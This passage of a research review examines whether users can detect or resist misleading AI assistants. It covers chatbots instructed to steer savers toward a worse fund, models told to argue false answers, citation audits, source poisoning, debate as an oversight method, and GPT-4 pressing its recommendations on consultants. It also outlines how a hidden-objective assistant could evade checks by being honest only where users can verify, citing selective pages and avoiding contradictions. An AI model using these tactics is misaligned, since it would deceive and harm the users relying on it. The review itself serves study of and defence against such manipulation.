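The AI had no hidden objective, so this is evidence about ordinary reliance. If the finding carries over to manipulation, an assistant could steer someone on a moral question without a good argument, as long as it avoided a ridiculous one. Giving bad advice would also do little to reduce users' trust, since they never find out that moral advice was wrong in the way they might find out that a fund charged too much.

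### Facts that need a calculation

The savings experiment by Greubel and colleagues is the clearest case of people who have all the facts and still go wrong. As before, the final sum is proportional to (x − β)(1 − α) for a payment x, a commission β and a management fee α. If A has the lower commission and B the lower management fee, the two are equally good when

x = [β_B(1 − α_B) − β_A(1 − α_A)] / (α_A − α_B).

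A is better for smaller payments and B for larger ones. Suppose A charges £1 per purchase and 2% at the end, and B charges £2 and 1%. The two are equal at a payment of (2 × 0.99 − 1 × 0.98) / 0.01 = £100.

| Payment each period | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | 49 × 0.98 = £48.02 | 48 × 0.99 = £47.52 |
| £100 | 99 × 0.98 = £97.02 | 98 × 0.99 = £97.02 |
| £200 | 199 × 0.98 = £195.02 | 198 × 0.99 = £196.02 |

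If an assistant recommends B to someone paying £50 because of its low management fee, two multiplications expose the bad advice.

An even shorter method is to express the commission as a percentage of the payment and add the management fee. For a £50 payment, that gives 2% + 2% = 4% for A and 4% + 1% = 5% for B. The fund with the lower total is always the better one when commission times management fee is the same for both, as it is here and in the experiment.

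In each of six periods, participants received 100 units of play money and decided how much to invest before they saw the exact fees. They then chose between provider A, which charged a commission of 2 units and a management fee of 9%, and provider B, which charged 6 units and 3%. Provider A was cheaper for investments below about 66.7 units, and provider B was cheaper above that.

Participants kept what their plan earned, at 400 units to the pound, so better choices paid slightly more. Under this rule, someone who invested all 100 units lost about 6 pence on average by choosing the worse provider, and nobody could lose more than about 13 pence. Participants therefore had little reason to work out the figures, and people may take more care with a real pension.

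A group of 300 savers chose without advice. Three other groups of 600 savers each got advice from a neutrally presented chatbot, a chatbot presented as their bank's, or another participant. Each adviser promoted a provider drawn at random. The human advisers, and the participants who played the bank, earned £2.50 if the saver chose the promoted provider. Savers in the human-adviser and bank-chatbot groups knew that a bonus depended on their choice, but not which choice triggered it.

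Without advice, 63.7% chose the better provider.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The researchers ran the groups on different days, so the comparison with no advice isn't fully randomised. Adjusting for differences between participants changes the effects only slightly, to +21.6 and −30.2 points. The 53-point gap between the neutral chatbot's two results is more reliable, because the researchers randomised which provider it promoted.

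The advisers in the main human group were lay people, although the University of Bayreuth's press release describes the AI as more persuasive than human financial advisers. In a smaller exploratory group, the advisers said they worked in finance. When these advisers promoted the worse provider, 38.4% of savers still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbots combined, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

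The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which picked the better provider in 99% of 1,000 test cases when the researchers asked it neutrally. For the experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbots to answer in at most three short sentences, avoid formulas, calculate only if the saver explicitly asked for something simple, and subtly steer undecided savers to the assigned provider. The chatbots therefore didn't need to hide either fee. They talked about fees in about nine out of ten conversations but didn't volunteer the calculation. Savers most often sent a single message, with no follow-up question.

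### Whom did the chatbots mislead?

Splitting the savers by how much they invested shows who was right to begin with.

| | B was better (invested 67 or more) | A was better (invested 66 or less) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly without advice | 87.7% | 28.1% |
| Neutral chatbot promoted the worse provider | 48.4% | 15.8% |
| Bank chatbot promoted the worse provider | 47.9% | 18.9% |
| Neutral chatbot promoted the better provider | 95.0% | 74.4% |
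| Bank chatbot promoted the better provider | 93.3% | 85.6% |

The chatbots talked many larger investors out of the correct choice, B. These investors had higher financial literacy on average, and the press release presents them as financially capable people whom AI can mislead. But it is doubtful how many of them had worked out that B was correct. Without advice, 88% of larger investors chose B, but so did 72% of smaller investors, for whom it was wrong. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may simply look for the lowest management fee. If so, many larger investors were right by luck, and the chatbots only had to persuade them to drop a rule of thumb.

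Financial literacy gave some protection. Savers whose adviser promoted the worse provider were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose well for each extra correct answer on a four-question test, after adjusting for other characteristics. The test was too easy to identify experts, though. At least half of the participants answered every question correctly, and none of the questions involved comparing fees.

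Working in finance didn't clearly help. In the same adjusted comparisons, finance workers were 14 to 20 points less likely than people in skilled trades to choose well when given bad advice, although neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. Self-rated financial experience made almost no difference. Savers were more likely to resist bad advice when the mistake would cost more, by about 0.6 points for each unit between their investment and the dividing line.

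### Questions the user can't judge

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested psychology students on 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions had correct answers but were hard to judge without expertise. The students chose between two options for each question and rated their confidence. They got about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to invent information. The students were not allowed to look anything up.

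In the first two experiments, the last conversation was about a question the student felt unsure about, with average confidence just above 20%. The model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded the student 79% of the time in the first experiment and about 89% in the second, and was about as persuasive when its answer was false as when it was true.

The third experiment, with 420 students, ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. A conversation still persuaded 42% to switch to the wrong answer, while a one-line message stating the wrong answer persuaded 17%.

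Certainty therefore made students harder to persuade, but it didn't fully protect them. The three experiments differed in other ways, so the drop from 89% to 42% can't be attributed to certainty alone. Each additional 10 points of confidence was associated with about 11% lower odds of being persuaded in the first experiment and about 24% lower odds in the second.

Students who felt sure of an answer were easier to persuade when that answer was wrong. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, which covered questions students felt sure about, the model changed the student's mind 84% of the time when the student was wrong and 57% of the time when the student was right. Students who were right probably had some knowledge to support their answer, which made a false argument harder to accept. Their advantage disappeared on questions where they felt unsure.

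The third experiment also randomly varied whether students saw the correct answer after each decision. In the first four rounds, the model argued for the truth with some students and for falsehoods with others. In the fifth round, it always argued for a falsehood. The table shows how often it succeeded in conversation.

| Model's record in the first four rounds | Student saw the correct answers | Student didn't see them |
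|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without the answers, students were at least as likely to follow a model that had been wrong four times as one that had been right (the 10-point difference could be due to chance). With the answers, they became much warier of the model that had been wrong, but also more willing to follow the one that had been right, which then misled two thirds of them. An assistant with a hidden objective could exploit this by being honest wherever users can find out the truth and misleading them only where they can't.

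Seeing the answers didn't reveal the motive either. In the first experiment, students who had seen the model argue for four wrong answers rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

### Trust and personality

Some people may be easier to influence than others, whatever they know about the subject. In the Talk2AI project, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly chats with an AI model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Each person discussed one topic with one of four models throughout. After every chat, participants rated how strong their initial arguments were and how much the conversation had changed their views.

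Conviction stayed fairly stable from week to week. People who reported more change tended to trust AI models more and to be more agreeable, more extraverted and fonder of effortful thinking. Trust was the strongest positive predictor of reported change.

The "only" in the paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The study had no control group, and participants gave their first ratings after the first chat, so the study could have missed an early shift in conviction. People who trust AI may also be more willing to say it changed their minds. The assistants had no hidden objective. The researchers recorded whether participants were familiar with models such as ChatGPT, but not how much they knew about the topic.

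The result on effortful thinking also seems to conflict with that of Jones and colleagues, whose students resisted persuasion best if they enjoyed thinking hard, but the two may be compatible. Someone who enjoys thinking hard may spot the flaw in a false claim about physics, yet take a reasonable argument about climate policy more seriously than someone who ignores the argument. In both studies, enjoying effortful thinking is different from knowing the subject.

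### Why expertise may protect less than expected

An expert has to apply her knowledge to the case in front of her. The saver can't work out which of two fee structures is cheaper at 50 a month just from knowing that fees reduce returns, and knowing that management fees usually matter most would lead her to B, the more expensive one. An assistant promoting B can mislead her without contradicting anything she knows.

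Bad advice can also do more harm to people who would choose well on their own. In the savings experiment, bad advice from the neutral chatbot cut correct choices by 39 points among larger investors but by only 12 among smaller ones, most of whom were already choosing the wrong provider. When the chatbot promoted A, the share choosing A rose by 39 points among larger investors, for whom A was wrong, and by 46 points among smaller ones, for whom it was right. The greater harm to larger investors therefore doesn't mean that they were more gullible.

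None of these studies tested specialists on a problem from their own field with an assistant that was trying to mislead them. A pension analyst who compares fees every day might do the sum automatically. The results for finance workers and confident students suggest only that a general background in finance or a feeling of certainty is a poor substitute for doing the sum.

### Why comparing subjects doesn't isolate scarcity

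How much users can check does not by itself explain the differences between subjects in Akbulut and colleagues' study. Effects relative to the control group were larger in finance than in policy, which fits that explanation, because people can draw on years of news in a policy debate but know nothing about an invented fund. But the supplements in the health task were also invented, and the effects there were the smallest.

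Too many other things changed along with the subject to isolate its effect, including how persuasive the control group's cards were and how cautious the model seemed. People also had existing opinions about policy, and they risked their money in different ways across the tasks. Comparing separate studies is harder still, because their control groups differ too.

To isolate the effect of scarce information, a trial would have to keep the subject and the assistant the same and randomly vary what users can check before they decide. A search found no such trial with a manipulative assistant, though one may exist. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest, but its students saw the correct answer only after each decision, too late to help with that question.

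The savings experiment would be easy to adapt by giving half of the savers an on-screen calculator that shows the final sum with each provider. If they still chose the worse provider after using it, a lack of evidence would not explain why the chatbot's advice is so effective.

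## Do source links protect users?

Assistants that search the web usually attach source links to their answers. These links seem to give users something outside the conversation to check an answer against, which the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues lacked.

A user who opens a link and reads the page can check what the assistant said and may find that it is wrong. But if she only sees the link, she may trust the assistant more whatever is on the page, because links, like footnotes in a book, suggest reliability. Suppose the chatbot recommends provider B to the saver with 50 a month and links to B's full fee schedule. A saver who opens the link can find the commission that makes B the worse choice, but to one who doesn't, the link only makes the bad advice look well documented.

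### Trust without checking

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five numbered citations with each answer, and hovering over a number showed the web address. Some participants got addresses from a Google search on the text of the answer, while others got addresses picked at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon could come with a link about mortgages.

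Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points, a gain the researchers didn't test separately. Given how much the ratings varied, a gain of that size could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats each participant's ten ratings as independent, which makes all these effects look more certain than they are.

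Participants hovered over a citation in only 10% of the answers with citations, and they trusted those answers less. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but participants chose when to check, so they may have checked answers they already doubted. For example, if 80 people rated an answer 8 for trust, 20 others doubted it and rated it 5, and only the doubters checked, trust would average 5 among those who checked and 8 among the rest, even if checking changed nobody's mind.

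Ding and colleagues expected distrust to lead to checking. Participants who hovered over a random citation also didn't trust the chatbot significantly less on later questions, so there is little sign that what people found affected their trust. Measuring how checking affects trust would require an experiment that randomly assigns who checks.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. They rated answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, and another of 814 saw the same answers without them. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. This effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the paper's main table,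 because a test that reshuffled people between groups gave a p-value of 0.03.

In some answers, the researchers also replaced a single link with one that was broken or irrelevant. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant, and Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid. But the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link in an answer were bad. The confidence interval also includes a drop of about 0.05 points, a little over half of what the links had added.

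One answer contained a mistake that the researchers had not introduced. Asked how governments fight inflation, Google had included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and had cited an article on how governments fight deflation. The link worked, and anyone who opened it could have discovered the mistake. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which links significantly raised trust.

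### Links and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether links lead people to better answers, which trust ratings don't show. The research began with a study of 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources.

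In the first round, ChatGPT's initial reply was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants accepted the wrong answer in 9 of them. Over both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant who had accepted its answer noticed the error after checking the sources.

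However, people still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources. Asking follow-up questions rarely changed an answer (3 of 47 cases) but often made people more confident (19 of 47).

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered eight factual questions with two options each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered any given question correctly. Each question came with a reply from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the reply included an explanation and whether it included three links. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web.

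| | Neither | Explanation only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Source links shown without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The 6-point rise doesn't appear to be statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002).

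Most assistants explain their answers, so the last column is closest to ordinary use. People who saw both an explanation and links accepted 77% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 78% for people who saw neither. In this experiment, links did little more than offset the harm done by a persuasive explanation.

Participants in the same experiment also treated links as a sign of reliability. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47% with links alone, and to 26% with both links and an explanation. Links therefore led some people away from the wrong answer, but made participants in general more confident in whatever answer they chose.

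Contradictions in the explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. In one wrong answer, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so something else about those three questions could explain part of the difference.

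### How often people open links

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened at least one link in 26% of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly more often than those who had links but didn't open them (37% vs. 24%), but most of their answers were still wrong. People chose whether to click, as they chose whether to hover in the earlier study, so some of the difference may be because more careful participants opened links.

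People open links far less often outside the laboratory. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to those pages. They also clicked ordinary search results less often when there was an overview (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one) and were more likely to stop browsing (26% compared with 16%). These gaps remained after adjusting for the type of question, but the study can't show that the overviews caused them.

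The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks on only the first three cited links, and they collected the overviews in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. Many searches also have little at stake, and people may check more carefully when choosing a pension than when looking up an actor's age. The figure describes search summaries, so the rate could differ in a long conversation with an assistant.

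### How often the page supports the claim

Opening a link is useful only if the page is relevant to the answer. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) examined the citations in reports that 14 AI models wrote after searching the web. The researchers checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. The table shows results for five of the models.

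| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Opening a link to see whether it works and seems relevant is therefore a poor test of whether the page supports the claim. Nearly all links pass that check, but with most of these models the page fails to support the claim about half the time.

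Models cited sources less accurately when they could do more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited page fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. A report that looks thoroughly researched may therefore have less reliable citations than a quick answer.

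These figures probably overstate the problem. A language model did the judging, although people reviewed a sample of its decisions. The method also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, so some of the failures it counted involve claims the link was never meant to support.

Other audits produced very different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a newer benchmark, based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

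Much of the disagreement may come from how strictly each audit defines support. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), 37.4% of 4,649 genuine citations that three models gave for biomedical questions fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Counting partial support as support would raise the first figure to 84%. A user deciding on a medical treatment might need the stricter standard, because the unsupported part of a claim could be the dose.

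An answer can be correct even if the pages it links to don't fully support it. The AI start-up Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the audit covered 4,326 searches, and the overviews were correct 85% of the time with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google says the study has "serious holes".

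If the audit is right, a linked page's failure to support an answer is now weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose that the linked pages never fully support a wrong answer. Out of every 100 answers from Gemini 2, 15 would then be wrong and unsupported, and 0.37 × 85 ≈ 31 would be correct but unsupported. A user who found that an answer was unsupported could infer a 32% chance that it was wrong. With Gemini 3, the same calculation gives 9 / (9 + 0.56 × 91), or 15%. Careless citations by honest assistants thus make a dishonest one somewhat harder to detect, because users learn that unsupported answers are usually correct.

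### When links help

The three experiments measured different things, so their findings about links seem to disagree. Two of them, by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, asked how much people trusted an answer. The third, by Kim and colleagues, also recorded whether people ended up with the right one. Links made people more trusting or more confident in all three. They also reduced agreement with wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the only one that measured it, but the conditions there favoured checking.

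Those conditions were unusually good for checking sources. The researchers found that the linked pages were all real and relevant, and generally accurate. Many questions had a short factual answer, so a reader who found the right line on the page could see at once that Theta was wrong. Participants also had little else to do, since they were paid to answer the questions and told not to search elsewhere.

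The benefit of source links may depend largely on how many people open them. When Theta was wrong, links raised the share of correct answers from 19.5% to about 27.5%, averaged over replies with and without explanations. People opened a link in 25% of these cases. If the whole 8-point gain came from opening links, it would shrink to roughly 0.3 points if only 1% of users opened one. The gain could be larger if the people who click are those who most need to. Any effect links have as a sign of reliability wouldn't shrink in the same way, because it doesn't require clicking.

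That effect on trust is small, about 0.4 points out of 10 in one experiment and 0.1 out of 7 in the other, so there is little reason to think that links alone make users gullible. But links don't protect users who never open them, and the evidence suggests they make those users slightly more trusting.

Links are most likely to reduce overreliance when the user opens them, the page is accurate, and it contains a fact that she can recognise as contradicting the assistant's conclusion. B's fee schedule meets the last condition for the saver only if she does the multiplication. No page could meet that condition for someone wondering whether to lend money to a brother.

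### When the assistant chooses its sources

These studies mostly concern honest error. Kim and colleagues had Theta give wrong answers, but they did not choose its links to hide the errors. They found links for each wrong answer by asking Perplexity why that answer was correct, and the search still returned pages with mostly accurate information, including some that contradicted Theta.

An assistant with a hidden objective could avoid such pages and instead send the saver to one on B's website that advertises the low management fee but doesn't mention the commission. This citation would pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' tests, since the link works, the page is on topic and it supports the claim. A saver who opened the page would find the assistant's statement confirmed. An operator could also have the page written for this purpose (the next section covers poisoned sources).

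Better citation accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because a manipulative assistant could score 100% on a citation audit, while a careless but honest one might score 50% and still give good advice.

Users also can't see what an assistant found and left out. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the claims in assistants' answers with both the pages they cited and the other pages their searches returned. The cited pages supported most of the claims that had any support, but some claims were supported only by pages the assistant retrieved and didn't cite. An honest assistant that does this is only citing incompletely, but a manipulative one could read both fee schedules, cite only the page that favours B, and leave the saver no sign that it had seen the other.

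An unusual set of links is weak evidence of manipulation, because two honest assistants may cite quite different pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes an audit that found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. The paper also warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved.

Because of the variety, a saver who runs her own search for "provider B purchase commission" is likely to see pages that her chatbot didn't choose. But she will only search for those words if she already knows that purchase commissions exist.

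## Does checking the evidence correct a misled user?

Suppose the saver finds out about B's purchase commission, but only after the chatbot has spent ten minutes recommending B. By then she favours B and has several reasons to, so she may decide that the commission doesn't matter much.

### New evidence after a first decision

In *The Illusion of Choice*, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that bases its answers on documents it looks up, as assistants with web search do. Someone can make such an assistant mislead people by planting misleading documents where it will find them, which researchers call poisoning its sources. The operator can also instruct it to slant whatever it finds. Choi and colleagues used both methods together in an invented decision task with a known right answer. Some people used the manipulated assistant and others used a neutral one. AI agents, which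 make decisions on a user's behalf, faced the same choice.

*The Illusion of Choice* reports that manipulation lowered accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. When new evidence arrived, 40% of people corrected their first decision, compared with 93% of agents. The agents' success suggests that the new evidence was enough to identify the right answer, and that most people saw it but didn't use it. Agents may also just switch more readily to whatever they read last.

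A correction rate of 40% leaves many people misled. Suppose 90 out of 100 people choose correctly with the neutral assistant and 40 out of 100 with the manipulated one. If 40% of the 60 who chose wrongly correct themselves, 24 people recover and 36 still have the wrong answer. Since 10 would have been wrong anyway, the late evidence reduces the number of extra wrong answers from 50 to 26, or by roughly half.

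People also found it hard to tell whether the assistant had manipulated them. Even after a disclosure, only 60% of those in the manipulated group recognised the manipulation. Among people who had not been manipulated, 30% thought they had been. At these rates, if one assistant in ten were manipulative, 6 of every 100 users would rightly suspect their assistant and 27 would wrongly suspect it, so most suspicions would be mistaken.

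The abstract gives no sample sizes for these figures, so their margins of error are unknown. The 50-point loss is also the largest rather than the average. The 40% could be because people trusted the assistant more than the new evidence, or because they dislike changing an answer they have already given.

### Looking for evidence with an answer in mind

People may do no better when they look for the evidence themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 difficult questions over several weeks. The questions each had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and finally spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time,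 but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

After roughly 16 hours of research per person, participants answered 74% of the questions correctly. Someone who did no research and always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

Doing their own research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants grew more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. If an answer contains nine correct statements and one mistake, most checks will make it look better. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't remove the problem.

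Doing research helped participants somewhat, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But reading the answer first may have held some of them back. A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The scores of those 106 were much closer together, as you would expect if GPT-4's answers pulled both stronger and weaker participants towards 75%. However, ten people are too few to establish this, and they weren't assigned to the group at random.

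Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, it suggested looking up the two verbs that differed between the options. The lists didn't help, as this group scored 73%. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to guide a non-expert's research well. These lists were meant to help, but an assistant promoting B could give the saver a similar list that leaves out commissions.

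### Hearing both sides

One way to counter confirmation bias is to show people the case for the other answer. Recchia and colleagues tried this in another experiment, in which 192 people each answered four questions on similar subjects. Half of them read two arguments by GPT-4, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned GPT-3.5, an older model, for as long as they liked. When the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

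People who had read both arguments ended up with 73% of answers correct, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But they were harder to sway. The odds they gave to the model's answer roughly tripled on average during the conversation, while the others' odds rose about fivefold. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate.

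The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, so it needs to be replicated. Reading both arguments also left people's confidence less well matched to their accuracy. Doubting a model that is right three times out of four is often a mistake. But when an assistant has a hidden objective, the cases where it is wrong are the ones that matter to the user.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters argue for opposite answers over several rounds, each attacking the other's case, and a judge decides who is right. In one version, the debaters can read a source text that the judge can't see. They quote it to support their arguments, and the judge sees a mark next to each quotation that matches the text.

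Suppose the saver is the judge and can't open the fee schedules. The debater for B quotes B's management fee of 1%, and the mark shows that the quotation is genuine. If she heard only this debater, the mark would make selective advice more convincing. But the debater for A also wants to win, so it quotes B's commission of 4 on every purchase, which is marked as genuine too. The marks prevent both debaters from inventing fees, and competition leads one to reveal the fee that the other would rather leave out. The saver still has to do the calculation, unless the debater for A does it for her.

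Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Consultancy is close to the direct tests of manipulation described earlier. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In a similar set-up, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues point out that stronger consultants had the opposite effect in that study, because judges agreed with them more often whether they were right or wrong. Persuasive skill seems to harm the judge unless an equally skilled opponent can answer it, in which case it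 seems to help.

Later experiments tested whether debate helps people who start with the wrong belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used little-known facts about science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

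| Subject | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, judges improved after a debate and didn't after hearing one adviser. In the COVID-19 experiment, the single adviser also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

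The gains were modest, however. The judges of science and technology claims were right only 58% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for guessing. They had also started about 10 points lower than the group with one adviser, so they had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 judges in one group and 80 in the other, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the 9-point gap in final accuracy. Debate also did not clearly improve judges' answers to a different question on the same subject. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 46% correct to 65%, but people usually make decisions such as choosing a savings plan without a group vote.

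Debaters can also manipulate judges through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story, but devices such as jargon and extra length still shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

### Asking the assistant to defend its answer

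Most users have no one to argue against their assistant, but they can question it themselves. In the experiment where people questioned GPT-3.5, each of the 192 participants had one case in which the model's direct answer was wrong. Participants still got the answer right in 72 of these cases. In 20 of the 72, the model changed its position and supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies to different questions. The other 12 had little to do with good questioning. In some, for example, participants already knew the answer or selected it by accident.

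Skilful questioning therefore helped in about one in five cases where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method depends on the model being inconsistent, and that a competent deceiver would avoid contradictions. If an assistant makes only accurate statements about B's management fee, the user has no contradictions to find.

Questioning an AI assistant's answer can also prompt more persuasion from the assistant. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered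 the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept to its conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of tactics, including claims to credibility, more arguments and more attempts to build rapport.

Nobody had told GPT-4 to win these arguments, so an assistant instructed to promote B might defend it even more strongly. But the study is limited as evidence about users, because Walsh doesn't report how many consultants gave in or how often the recommendation GPT-4 defended was bad. Consultants probably pushed hardest when they disagreed most, so it's hard to tell how much their pushing changed the replies. GPT-4 is also an old model, and later ones may give way more easily.

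In the study by Kim and colleagues, follow-up questions to ChatGPT rarely changed people's answers but often made them more confident. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier experiment and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with a model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. This may only mean that people ask more when a question is hard.

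Cross-examining the assistant helps a user most when it exposes a contradiction, because she can see the contradiction for herself. If the assistant defends its answers well, she learns mainly that it can argue for them, and little about whether they are true.

### Asking a second AI

Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat and suggests that companies use a second AI system to criticise the first one's output, but the article describes no test of either remedy. Unless the same operator runs both systems, the second one's operator has no stake in the first one's answer. The second AI also has no earlier statements to stay consistent with. Its value depends on how often it is right and whether users notice when it is wrong.

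He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested AI fact-checkers with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a 5-point scale. They discussed each headline with a chatbot that searched the web, then rated it again. The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by restricting the news sites each could search and telling each which political outlook to convey. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

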